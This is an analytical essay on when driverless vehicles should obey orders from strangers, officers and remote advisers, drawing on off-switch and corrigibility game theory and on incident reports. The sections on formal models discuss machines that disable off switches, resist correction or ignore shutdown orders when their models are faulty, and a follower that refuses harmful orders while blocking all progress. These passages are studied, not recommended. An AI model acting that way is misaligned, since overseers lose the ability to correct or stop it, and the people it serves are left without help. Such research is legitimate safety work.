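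In general, a perfect answer is worth the smaller of *pR* and (1 − *p*)*C*. Its value is greatest at the compliance threshold, where the two are equal. The maximum is about 18 for the red light and less than 1 for the signal to stop, so in the second case the taxi should stop and, if necessary, ask afterwards.

Real answers are imperfect. Suppose a remote adviser approves 90 per cent of genuine officers and 10 per cent of impostors. At *p* = 0.7 the remaining expected loss is 0.7 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.4 from officers she rejects and 0.3 × 0.1 × 200 = 6 from impostors she approves, or 7.4 in total. Her answer reduces the expected loss by 6.6, which is still more than the loss of 4 from the delay. If she approves 20 per cent of impostors, the remaining loss is 13.4, and her answer reduces it by only 0.6. An adviser who has only the vehicle's camera images may not do much better. Remote help can also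 be so slow that the delay cancels the benefit of a good answer.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) presents a program that uses a similar calculation to decide whether a robot should execute, question or refuse an instruction. The program treats an order from an unauthorised person as unsafe. It assigns a penalty of 20 to executing an unsafe instruction and 4 to refusing a clear one. The penalty for asking a question is 1 if the instruction is clear and 2 if it is unsafe, because an insistent person may still persuade the robot. If every instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot executes when the probability of a clear instruction is above 18/19, or about 0.95, refuses when it is below 2/5, and asks in between.

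Without the option of asking, the same losses would give a threshold of 20/24, or 0.83, so being able to ask raises the confidence needed to obey. For the taxi, if getting a perfect answer adds a loss of 4, obeying without asking is best only when 200(1 − *p*) is less than 4, or when *p* is above 0.98. Even with the vest and the patrol car, the probability is only 0.94, so the taxi should ask before it crosses.

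Derner fitted the program to household instructions and tested it with three small language models, each with and without a short reasoning step. The program executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. Its average loss per household instruction was 0.28, against 0.57 to 0.83 for two prompting methods and a robot agent without the program. One of those methods told the model the losses, so having a separate program calculate the decision seems to work better than asking the model to weigh them. The advantage was less consistent in robot settings the program had not been fitted to, where it was statistically significant in 9 of 18 comparisons. Derner chose which designs to compare after seeing some test results, which may have made the final design look better than it is. The tests covered only written decisions, and each decision took eleven answers from a model, which could be too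 slow for a moving car.

A vehicle can sometimes get an answer by moving to where it can see better. *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2022), a Waymo patent, describes weighing the information the vehicle expects to gain against the risk of moving. Goodall reproduces an example from an earlier Google patent by the same inventors, in which a vehicle waits behind a truck that hides the traffic light. Moving to the left lane would reveal the light but carries six small risks. One is a collision with an oncoming vehicle, which has a magnitude of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01 per cent, giving a penalty of 2. The six penalties total 8, so the information must be worth more than 8 to justify the move. If the vehicle plans to turn right, leaving its lane adds another 50. The taxi at the junction could use the same calculation to decide whether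 to creep forward for a better look at the officer.

Waiting for an answer also has risks, which simple models can miss. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) chooses a cutoff by adding the penalty for a robot's errors to the penalty for deferring to a fallback. When the penalty for errors was small compared with that for deferring, the best policy accepted every prediction. When it was 20 times as large, the best policy deferred often. The paper assumes a fixed penalty for deferring and ignores later failures of the fallback. Neither simplification holds when a taxi blocks an ambulance while waiting for advice.

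### Commands and evidence

A stranger runs into the road and shouts that the bridge ahead is down. He is almost certainly not entitled to give the vehicle orders, but he may be right, so the vehicle should consider how likely it is that the bridge is down.

Let *h* be that probability, *D* the loss from an unnecessary detour and *H* the loss from driving on to a broken bridge. By the same reasoning as before, the taxi should turn back when *h* is above *D* / (*D* + *H*). With *D* = 2 and *H* = 1,000, the threshold is about 0.002. Suppose that one bridge in 10,000 is down and such a warning is 100 times as likely when the bridge is down as when it is standing. The warning raises *h* to about 0.01, five times the threshold, so the taxi should turn back.

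If false warnings become ten times as common, *h* falls to about 0.001 and a detour is no longer worthwhile. Slowing down enough to stop if a gap appears would still be worthwhile if it costs only 0.1, because its threshold is then about 0.0001. Evidence can therefore justify a small precaution when it is too weak to justify a large one. The taxi can also check the claim by looking at the road or asking the operator whether other vehicles have crossed. The patent *Using behavior of objects to infer changes in a driving environment* describes a related approach, inferring changes on the road from how others behave.

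An instruction can be a command, evidence or both. A command from someone with the authority to give it can permit something that is normally illegal, such as crossing on red. Evidence changes only what the vehicle should believe about the road. If a bystander truthfully reports that the junction is clear, the vehicle still has to wait at the red light. Strangers' warnings and unofficial signs are evidence, so the vehicle should respond to them only in ways that were already allowed.

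An officer's wave usually gives the taxi permission to cross and is also evidence that the officer has stopped the cross traffic. The permission can be valid even when the evidence is misleading, as when the officer has not seen an approaching bus.

### Checking for collisions first

The compliance threshold does not account for the risk of colliding with the bus. If the person is certainly an officer, *p* is 1 and under the rule the taxi should obey, regardless of approaching traffic. Engineers could add the risk of a crash to the expected loss of obeying, but there are good reasons to check it separately and rule out any movement whose collision risk exceeds a fixed limit before considering who gave the order.

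An impostor can raise *p* by wearing a costume, but the costume does not change the risk of hitting the bus. With a separate limit on collision risk, someone who fools the recognition software still cannot make the taxi drive into traffic that its sensors can see. The vehicle also predicts the paths of other vehicles far more often than it judges people's authority, so its collision estimates are probably more reliable. If everything went into one sum, a very large *R* at a major emergency could justify a dangerous crossing based on a poor estimate of *p*.

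Checking for collisions first also makes mistaken compliance less harmful. If the taxi crosses only when the cross traffic has stopped or is far away, obeying an impostor will rarely cause a crash. If this reduces *C* from 200 to 40, the threshold falls from 0.91 to 40/60, or 0.67, and the overlapping cues that gave *p* = 0.82 would now be enough. A good view of the junction can therefore partly make up for weak proof of identity. *C* does not fall to zero, because the sensors may miss a cyclist and because crossing without a valid order is still an offence.

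Specialists in automated driving seem to favour a similar order. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 of them, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. Each watched a video in which an automated car follows a cyclist at half its normal speed. The opposite lane is empty, but solid double yellow lines forbid overtaking, and the passenger has a meeting to get to. Several specialists thought the car should overtake. Only one, the specialist in law, explicitly said it should stay behind. Across the interviews, the specialists treated safety as non-negotiable and obedience to traffic law as conditional.

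This support is only indirect, because nobody in the video gives the car an instruction and the questions were mostly about what would happen rather than what should happen. Overtaking a cyclist on an empty road is also much less dangerous than crossing a junction on a red light.

One of the specialists pointed out that a car that accepted no risk would never move, so the collision limit cannot be zero. A rule that puts safety first can also go wrong if it ignores probabilities. Goodall describes a proposed system that avoids pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. Facing a likely crash with another car, it might accelerate for a 1 per cent chance of escape, even though braking would make the crash slow and much less severe. The taxi at the red light avoids this problem because it can stay where it is. On a motorway, where every option may exceed the limit,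 the vehicle should choose the one with the least expected harm.

### Objections to the threshold

Adding losses together hides who suffers them. If the taxi obeys a false officer, the harm falls on its passenger and on drivers in the cross street, whereas refusing a real one may harm a patient waiting for an ambulance. Goodall raises a similar concern about a patent in which a car between a large truck and a small car moves towards the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would, without being asked, have slightly more crashes so that truck drivers could have slightly fewer.

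A fixed rule also distributes harm, since a taxi that never crosses on red leaves the patient to bear the whole loss. The threshold at least requires someone to write down how much each loss counts. The operator should not make that choice alone, because it might give extra weight to its own bad publicity. A regulator could set the weights and cap the risk to any one person. One specialist interviewed by Suryana and colleagues argued that pedestrians and occupants deserve equal consideration regardless of wealth or vehicle ownership. This would rule out giving paying passengers extra weight, but it does not settle whether a small risk to many people outweighs a large risk to one.

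Another objection is that impostors are rare, so nobody has enough examples to estimate *p* well. But a rough estimate is enough when the possible harm is large and the precaution has little downside. For signals to stop, an estimate of 0.2 leads to the same decision as 0.9. One of the interviewed specialists similarly wanted vehicles to take precautions at junctions even when they are unsure whether a pedestrian or cyclist is there.

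The red-light case is harder because a modest error can move the estimate across the threshold. An operator could test the estimate by checking randomly chosen people who show the same set of cues. If it checked 32 and all were entitled, it could be 95 per cent confident that at least 91 per cent of such people are. That many checks is manageable, but the result may not hold in another city, or after impostors learn which cues work. Derner cites earlier research in which methods for correcting a model's probabilities made them worse in about a third of transfers to a new subject area. A vehicle should therefore use a range of values for *p*. If *p* could be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.95, the taxi should not cross on red without asking.

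The objection that fixed rules are easier to audit is stronger. An inspector can test whether a vehicle follows the rule "cross on red only for a uniformed officer beside a patrol car". Under an expected-loss rule, the taxi might obey a wave on Monday and refuse the same wave on Tuesday because its estimate fell from 0.92 to 0.90. A company could also hide a questionable judgement in the value it chose for *R*.

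Goodall argues that risk calculations are transparent because investigators can trace them after a crash, and engineers can then adjust the probabilities or the losses. This is only partly true if *p* comes from a neural network, because investigators could check the arithmetic without finding out why the network gave 0.92.

They could learn something from outside, however. *Ethics2vec* (2025) shows how to get some insight into an automated system's hidden losses from its error rates. Suppose that a share *b* of the people who wave at a taxi are entitled. At the threshold that minimises average loss,

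slope = (1 − *b*)*C* / (*bR*),

where the slope is the number of extra percentage points of genuine people the software would obey for each extra percentage point of impostors, if engineers lowered the threshold slightly. With *b* = 0.2 and *C* ten times *R*, the slope should be 40. If an auditor measured a slope of 4, the software would be treating the two mistakes as equally bad. Measuring this would take many staged encounters and the operator's cooperation in running the software at different settings.

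Fixed priorities also work less well in unusual situations. In the interviews, one specialist gave safety as a reason to stay behind the cyclist, while another gave it as a reason to overtake, because a slow car disrupts the traffic behind it. Suryana and colleagues conclude that fixed hierarchies of reasons are hard to build into vehicles. Their guidelines still fix some priorities. Safety always comes first, and the car follows the law by default but may depart from it within limits when more important values require it.

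Operators could get much of the benefit of both methods by calculating thresholds in advance and publishing them as a short list of rules for common instructions. A vehicle might briefly stop in traffic for anyone who signals it to, but cross on red only with strong proof of authority. Inspectors could test each rule on the road and ask the operator to justify the estimated losses behind it. In situations the list does not cover, the vehicle would make its own calculation or ask for help. Publishing the list would also show impostors which cues to fake, so the rule for red lights should require something hard to copy, such as confirmation from the police dispatcher.

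## Formal models of when a machine should obey

The compliance threshold helps a vehicle decide whether to obey someone who may have no authority. Artificial intelligence researchers have studied the related question of when a machine serves a person better by following her decision than by making its own, usually by modeling it as a game between one human and one machine. Most of these games are not about traffic, but they show which assumptions the case for obedience depends on. Those assumptions may not hold when the human is a stranger in the road.

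### The off-switch game

A machine with a goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which a machine would do better not to disable its off switch.

In their game the machine's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is. It has one action available, which is worth *U* to her. She knows *U*, while the machine has only a probability for each value that *U* might take. The machine moves first and has three options:

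- It can act without giving her a chance to object, which yields *U*.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then either allows it, which yields *U*, or switches the machine off, which yields 0.
- It can switch itself off, which also yields 0.

For a driverless taxi, the action might be taking a winding road that saves ten minutes. Suppose that this road is worth +10 to a passenger in a hurry and −20 to one who gets carsick, and that the taxi estimates a probability of 0.6 that she is in a hurry and 0.4 that she gets carsick. Keeping to the main road counts as switching off. The three options are then worth

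act without asking: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2;

keep to the main road: 0;

ask, if she always answers correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Asking is best because the passenger accepts the winding road only when it is good for her. For any human who always chooses correctly, the gain from deferring over the machine's next best option is

*G* = min{E[*U* | *U* > 0] P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] P(*U* < 0)}.

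The first term is the benefit the machine would miss by never acting, which is 6 for the taxi. The second is the harm it would do by always acting, which is 8. Neither term can be negative, so deferring to a faultless human never does worse than the alternatives. It does strictly better whenever the action could be either good or bad, even if the machine is fairly sure which.

This result depends on the human's choice being connected to the value of the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the human with lightning, which could also switch a machine off, but regardless of the action's value. If a random event let the taxi take the winding road with probability *q*, waiting for that event would be worth −2*q*, which is never better than keeping to the main road.

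### When the human makes mistakes

The paper gives the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The researchers write that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the toddler "a big red off ...". The car's task is clear, and a toddler could hardly recognise a fault in its driving.

In the taxi example, suppose that the passenger gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whichever answer is right. Asking her is then worth

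0.6(1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4*e* × 20 = 6 − 14*e*.

This is better than keeping to the main road as long as *e* is below 3/7, or about 0.43, so it is still slightly better to ask a passenger who answers wrongly four times in ten.

The more confident the machine is, the more reliable the human must be for asking to be worthwhile. If the probability that the passenger is in a hurry were 0.99, taking the winding road without asking would be worth 9.7. Asking would be worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, which is better only if she makes mistakes less than 2 per cent of the time. The toddler's case is similar, since the car is nearly certain what to do and the child is very unreliable.

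Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not use a fixed error rate. In their version, the human allows an action of value *U* with probability

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)),

where β measures how prone she is to error. At β = 10, the passenger would wrongly decline the good road 27 per cent of the time but wrongly accept the bad one only 12 per cent of the time, and asking would be worth about 3.4. Mistakes become rarer as the loss from them grows. That seems reasonable for a passenger choosing a route, but it would be a poor description of someone trying to cause harm.

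The researchers also derived a formula for a machine whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

*G* = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| P(correction).

P(correction) is the probability that the human overrules the machine's best guess. E[π′(*U*)] is the average rate at which her probability of allowing an action rises with its value. The first term is what the machine gains because her choices carry information, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. If she became less likely to allow an action as its value rose, as a saboteur would, E[π′(*U*)] would be negative and the machine could never gain by deferring.

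Engineers can't solve the problem by making a machine doubt everything. In the paper's simulations, the machine produced the most value when it was as uncertain as it had reason to be. When it was more uncertain than that, it deferred more readily but did less for the human, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

### Learning from orders

In the off-switch game, the machine proposes and the human approves. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) reversed these roles in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, so that the human gives orders and the machine decides whether to follow them. Their opening example is a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when she thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

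In their model, each action has a list of features φ, such as its speed and smoothness, and a list of weights θ describes how much the human cares about each feature. The value of an action *a* is

*V*(*a*) = θᵀφ(*a*),

which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The human knows θ. The machine has to infer it from her orders, some of which are mistakes. As before, costly mistakes are rarer than trivial ones. Both sides want the total value to be as high as possible.

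Two quantities describe how the machine treats the *n*th order, *o*ₙ. If *a*ₙ is the machine's action, then

obedience = P(*a*ₙ = *o*ₙ);

autonomy advantage Δₙ = E[*V*(*a*ₙ) − *V*(*o*ₙ)].

The autonomy advantage is the average benefit of letting the machine use its own judgement rather than follow every order. A machine that always obeys has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of 0, so a machine can only do better than this by sometimes disobeying.

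Suppose a taxi has learned from many rides that a passenger gives a point of smoothness three times the weight of a minute saved. A cobbled street saves four minutes and scores 1 for smoothness, so its value is 4 + 3 = 7. The main road saves one minute and scores 4, so its value is 1 + 12 = 13. If she taps the cobbled street by mistake and the taxi takes the main road, the advantage on that trip is 13 − 7 = 6.

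Milli and colleagues proved that this kind of disobedience improves results on average if the machine's model is correct. The best machine calculates the average θ implied by its starting beliefs and all the orders so far, then chooses the action with the highest value for that θ. Its advantage Δₙ is never negative in any round, and it is blindly obedient only if the human never makes mistakes. If its estimate of θ converges on the truth, Δₙ approaches the largest possible advantage, and the proportion of orders it obeys falls to the proportion that really are best. When the human makes more mistakes, the machine can eventually gain a larger advantage, but it learns more slowly because her orders are weaker evidence.

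Calculating the average θ can take too much computing in a complex setting. Maximum likelihood, which takes less, finds the θ that makes the orders so far most probable. If the size of the weights is limited, a machine that uses this method follows the first order it receives whenever any machine that acts on an estimate of θ would. Its actions also stay the same if its designers misjudge how error-prone the human is, whereas the theoretically best machine's actions can change.

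In simulations with 10 actions, 10 randomly generated features and β = 2, the maximum-likelihood machine earned more than a blindly obedient machine, and its advantage approached the maximum. Its obedience fell as it learned, until it followed the human only when her order was the best one.

### A machine with the wrong model

Those simulations gave the machine a complete list of the features the human cared about. When Milli and colleagues left relevant features off the list, the machine was less obedient than with the complete list, and its autonomy advantage could become negative, meaning it would have done better by obeying. When they added irrelevant features, the machine was more obedient and still had an autonomy advantage. Designers should therefore prefer a list that is too long to one that is too short.

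A small example in the paper helps explain why a poor model leads to disobedience. Three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the weights on the two features add up to *t*, the values of the actions are −*t*, 0 and *t*, so the middle action is never strictly the best. Suppose a car's model rated slow, medium and fast driving this way. It could represent a passenger who likes speed or one who dislikes it, but not one who finds slow driving tedious and fast driving dangerous. The car would treat every order to drive at medium speed as a mistake. The owner in the snow could have the same trouble if her car's model had no feature for an icy road.

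Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The machine obeys its first *B* orders without question. For each one, it then checks whether it would have followed that order if it had received no others. A maximum-likelihood machine with a good model should nearly always follow a first order, so the score

*S* = (number of orders it would have followed) / *B*

should be close to 1. If *S* is below 1 − ε, for some small ε, the model probably lacks something and the machine goes on obeying. Otherwise it starts to use its own judgement. With ten orders and ε = 0.15, for example, the model would have to account for at least nine of them.

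In simulations with a ten-order trial, this machine did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and equally well when they were not. But ten orders in dry weather would not reveal that a car's model ignores ice. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, makes the general form of this objection, which is that a machine protected against some errors in its model can still resist correction when it has others. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game.)

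Carey illustrates the danger with a programming error. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, while a safe one is worth 1. In one machine out of ten, a programmer has reversed a sign, so the machine scores the −50 outcome as +54. A faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the human orders, even if she tells it to shut down. The machine is faulty and the outcome is bad 5 per cent of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the average result. Since the human can never gain more than 2, she loses on average whatever she does.

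If programmers instead make the machine shut down whenever she orders it to, she can order the safe action and then a shutdown. Working machines then yield a payoff of 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. This fails if a faulty machine can find a route on which the shutdown order never reaches it.

Carey's argument favours giving vehicles an emergency stop that does not depend on the software's estimate of what people want. In his game, however, shutting down is harmless and only the rightful human can order it. A car may stop in a dangerous place, and the person demanding the stop may be a robber.

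Deference can also disappear as a machine learns. *cirl corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the problem of "fully updated deference", in which a machine that has learned everything it can has no uncertainty left and so no reason to defer. If it is wrongly certain that someone loves vanilla ice cream, it will not revise that belief when she asks for chocolate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their game, in which the human is the only source of information. A machine with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide by itself. A driverless vehicle has many other sources, including maps and its own sensors.

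### The 2017 and 2025 versions of the game

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) removes the assumptions about bell curves and particular patterns of error. It models the human as either rational, choosing what is best for her, or "anti-rational", choosing what is worst. Because she has only two choices, any kind of mistake can be described as a probability of choosing the worse one.

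The machine then needs only five numbers. They are the probability *g* that the action is good, its average values *v*₁ when good and *v*₂ when bad, and the probabilities *r*₁ and *r*₂ that the human chooses correctly in each case. Deferring is worth

*g r*₁*v*₁ + (1 − *g*)(1 − *r*₂)*v*₂.

The printed theorem has *r*₂ where it should have 1 − *r*₂, since a bad action goes ahead only when the human chooses wrongly. The proof has the correct term. With the taxi's numbers and an error rate of *e* in both cases, the corrected formula again gives 6 − 14*e*.

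It also allows the two error rates to differ. If the passenger wrongly declines the winding road 30 per cent of the time but never wrongly accepts it, asking her is worth 4.2. If she makes only the opposite mistake at the same rate, asking is worth 3.6. With these losses, a passenger is a worse judge if she accepts too easily than if she declines too easily.

An anti-rational human has payoffs exactly opposite to the machine's. Wängberg and colleagues meant this to represent mistakes. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) call it counterintuitive, since people who reason badly do not usually aim for the worst result. That criticism is fair if the model is meant to represent ordinary error, but the opposed payoffs also make it the closest of these models to a hostile stranger.

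Benavoli and colleagues also object that the machine in the 2017 version never learns what the human prefers. In their version, she first sends it examples of her preferences, such as preferring one amount of butter in a risotto to another. The machine uses them to estimate her preferences and how uncertain that estimate is. It then acts, does nothing or defers to her. The main results of the original game still hold. Deferring to a rational human is never a mistake, and deferring to an error-prone one can be best only if the machine is uncertain about her preferences.

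In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences, a method that kept a single best guess of the human's tastes, as an ordinary neural network might, never deferred. Three methods that also represented uncertainty made similar decisions to one another. A developer who wants a vehicle to defer at the right times therefore needs software that estimates how wrong it might be.

When messages have a drawback, such as taking up the passenger's time, a machine with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human, because it would learn nothing new from her answer. Benavoli and colleagues also prove that the human's best policy is to be honest, at least when her choices contain no random noise. She has no reason to deceive a machine that will use whatever she tells it for her benefit.

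### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the human knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side see only part of the situation. In its example, a human wants to delete some files and a machine has obtained code to do it. The human knows which operating system version she has, and the machine knows whether the code is old or new. The four combinations are equally likely, and the table gives the result of running the code in each.

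| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code would average −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it would average +2, for an overall average of 1. The pair does better if the machine runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The four results are then 3, −1, 0 and 5, which average 7/4. Always deferring to the human is therefore a mistake in this example, even though she is rational and wants the same thing as the machine.

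Garber and colleagues prove that if either the human or the machine knows everything the other knows, it can safely make the decision alone. When each knows something the other doesn't, the effects of more information are less predictable, and giving the human more can even make the machine defer less. For example, an officer may know that a gas main has burst while the taxi has detected a bus that he has not seen, so neither should decide everything alone.

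The paper also assumes that asking does not itself reduce utility, and cites Freedman and Gleave (2022) as showing that the original result depends on this assumption. If asking the taxi passenger reduced utility by 2, for example, asking would be worth 4 − 14*e*, and the highest acceptable error rate would fall from 0.43 to 0.29.

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a machine that can see dangers the human cannot, like a guide dog that refuses to lead its handler into traffic. The human knows which actions would reach the goal but can't tell harmful actions from merely unhelpful ones. The machine can, and it chooses whether to obey. It gains a point for blocking a harmful order and loses one for blocking a harmless order. If a safe path to the goal exists, the human and the machine reach the goal when both play their best strategies.

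In some situations, however, no available action reaches the goal, and every harmless action leads to another such situation. Under this scoring, the follower can stay in this "safety trap" indefinitely, gaining points for refusing harmful orders while the human makes no progress. A taxi rewarded only for preventing harm might likewise gain little by moving out of an ambulance's way. Hornig and Mirsky also assume that the surroundings never change and that the follower always recognises harm, but neither assumption holds on a road.

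### Applying the models to strangers

Most of these games assume that the human and the machine want the same outcome and that the human knows what it is. The first assumption fails if a stranger is hostile, or if he simply has interests of his own, like a resident who waves traffic down another street to keep his own street quiet. The second fails if the stranger is confused. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a machine modeled this way obeys shutdown requests properly. One condition is that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown, and operators cannot expect that of pranksters.

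Suppose a taxi has stopped behind a broken-down lorry and cannot see past it. As with the winding road, going round the lorry is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. A man standing beside the lorry can see the road ahead and either waves the taxi on or holds it back. If he always chooses what is worst for the taxi, *e* is 1 and following him is worth −8. The taxi would do better to ignore him, so the guarantee that deferring never hurts no longer holds.

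The calculation itself still works if *e* is the chance of error or malice. None of these papers extends the game in this way, and the figures that follow are illustrative. Let *m* be the probability that the man is hostile and always makes the worse choice, and let *w* be the error rate of well-meaning people. Then

*e* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*w*.

If *m* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.2, then *e* = 0.28 and following him is worth about 2.1, so the taxi should do as he signals. With the same *w*, following him stops being worthwhile when *m* reaches 2/7, or about 0.29. The taxi therefore needs to establish only that he is likely enough to be right, not that he is honest. The rule has the same form as the compliance threshold, but uses the probability that he is right instead of the probability that he is entitled.

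This version still assumes that a hostile person can do no more than pick the worse of the taxi's two options. A robber may do much greater harm once the taxi has stopped where he wants it. If *L* is the average loss from following a hostile person, deferring is worth

(1 − *m*)(6 − 14*w*) − *mL*.

With *L* = 8 the result is the same as before. With *L* = 100 and *w* = 0.2, following the man stops being worthwhile when *m* is only about 0.03.

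The vehicle also cannot use one value of *m* everywhere, because hostile people choose when and where to act. Well-meaning people may take more care when the stakes are high, but a robber would look for an occupied taxi on an empty street, where he can do the most harm. An error rate averaged over all the people who wave at taxis would be far too low for that situation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) takes a compatible approach to machines in general, defining how a machine should respond to shutdown requests only relative to particular circumstances, because different responses may be desirable in different ones.

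The learning methods are less suited to orders from strangers. The machine in Milli and colleagues' simulations improved by receiving many orders from the same person, but a taxi may receive only one order from a stranger. A maximum-likelihood machine is especially likely to follow a first order. Milli and colleagues regard this as giving people the benefit of the doubt, and recommend that robots err on the side of obedience while their models remain imperfect. This advice is sensible for the owner in the snow, who knows what she wants and has to live with the result, but much weaker for strangers, because an impostor needs the taxi to obey him only once. A fleet could learn faster by pooling the orders of many strangers, but pranksters could then corrupt what it learned.

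The proof that people gain by being honest also fails, because an impostor gains by sending the same signal as an officer. If the sensors can't distinguish the two, any rule that makes the taxi obey the officer will make it obey the impostor just as often. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for systems that give advice. In one example, two rivals each search one of two places for treasure, and share it if they both find it. Without advice, each gets half on average. Telling only one where it is raises that player's average share to three-quarters, but telling both leaves each with half. An adviser that can't tell the rivals apart therefore can't help the intended one.

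The parallel is loose because a vehicle usually has some evidence about who is waving. Better evidence lowers *m* for real officers without lowering it for impostors. The vehicle can also reduce *L* by checking for collisions before assessing who gave the signal.

That check also catches some mistakes by confused people. If a motorcycle is coming round the lorry, the taxi should stay where it is, whether the man waving it on is malicious or has not looked.

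## Stopping and asking a remote human

A taxi that stays behind a broken-down lorry because it cannot tell whether to obey a man's wave still needs a way to leave. Most operators rely on remote assistance from an employee who may be a thousand miles away. This works well if the answer comes quickly and the vehicle waits somewhere harmless, but in several recent emergencies neither condition was met.

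### From a doubt to an answer

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about their remote staff. Interiano (2026) replied for the lorry operator Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, giving an unusual road closure as an example of what makes a vehicle ask for help. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, replied that its cars ask when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even when they could confidently proceed. Waymo's advisers do not watch the cars between requests, so if a car misses an officer's signal altogether, it will not ask for help with it and an adviser will not have a chance to correct the mistake.

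The request goes to an available adviser whom the company has certified for that type of question. She may only have to check whether the cabin is clean, or she may have to find a path around an obstacle. She can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras (Tangermann, 2026, *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*). At Zoox, another robotaxi company, staff can also hear the car's surroundings and see its planned actions.

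The adviser replies with a fact, a choice of lane or a suggested path. The car checks a suggested path against its surroundings and may reject it or wait before following it. In one Waymo example, a cyclist was about to enter the suggested path, so the car waited until the road was clear before following it.

Waymo puts the median one-way transmission time at 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car usually resolves the problem before the adviser answers. The average is a poor guide to emergencies, when answers may be much slower.

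A car can keep driving while it waits for an answer. If it has to stop, it often stops at the place it is asking about, so a car that is unsure about crossing a junction will wait at that junction. If the connection fails, Waymo's cars are supposed to find a place to pull over, and Aurora's lorries might leave the motorway, but neither plan works in a street that is already full.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate committee on 4 February 2026 that the advisers "provide guidance" and "do not remotely drive the vehicles." TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025 and, according to Waymo, confirmed that it followed the industry's guideline on remote assistance. Tangermann objects that the advisers still make major decisions about where a vehicle goes. If the car asks whether it may proceed and then acts on the answer, the adviser has in effect made the decision, even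 though Peña is right that the car does the steering and can refuse a path.

### Eleven incidents in "When Stopping Fails"

Tandon and colleagues collected 11 publicly documented incidents from 2022 to 2026 for their June 2026 paper, *When Stopping Fails*. They drew on news reports, a California legislative hearing and filings by San Francisco officials. They labelled each incident by whether perception, planning or control had failed, and suggested an improvement.

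The researchers classed seven incidents as control failures, six as planning failures and five as perception failures, counting seven of the incidents in two categories. Robotaxis in Austin pulled over during severe weather and partly blocked a ramp, which the researchers classed as a planning failure because the cars had chosen poor places to stop. They classed the 2023 incident in which about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco as a control failure.

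Tandon and colleagues mainly argue that a fallback stop is not a neutral default. Stopping makes sense after a mechanical fault or the loss of a sensor, but at an emergency it adds work for responders who have only seconds to make their own decisions. They must call the company or disable the automated system before they can move the car. Tandon and colleagues therefore want vehicles to take guidance from people at the scene as well as from remote staff.

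A single blocked ambulance is enough to show that stopping can do harm, so this argument does not need a large sample. The counts of failure types are much less reliable. Five of the 11 incidents come from one hearing, and another involves a delivery robot. The car that "drove away from police officers" in the hearing may be the Cruise car that the researchers list separately under 2022, with a different label. The hearing also included a claim that a driverless car prevented police from responding to a mass shooting. This seems to refer to the Cruise incident of June 2023, where police said emergency vehicles could get past. In another case, a car dragged a pedestrian after a human driver had hit her, so the harm came at least partly from moving.

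Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and incomplete and that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently. They also did not count fallback stops that prevented a crash or inconvenienced nobody. Their list therefore cannot show how often stopping is the wrong choice.

### An ambulance and a fire engine in Austin

On 1 March 2026, a mass shooting at Buford's, a bar in Austin, killed three people and injured more than a dozen. An empty Waymo on its way to pick up a rider stopped across a nearby street. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, the car completely blocked it and inched forward as an ambulance tried to pass. A police car pulled up behind the Waymo, and an officer spoke to the company through the car's speaker system.

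Natario (2026) reported in *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* that the ambulance turned around. The officer got into the car, told the remote employee the car had to move, and drove it away. The video shows the road blocked for more than a minute. Police officials later said moving the car took a few minutes, according to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026).

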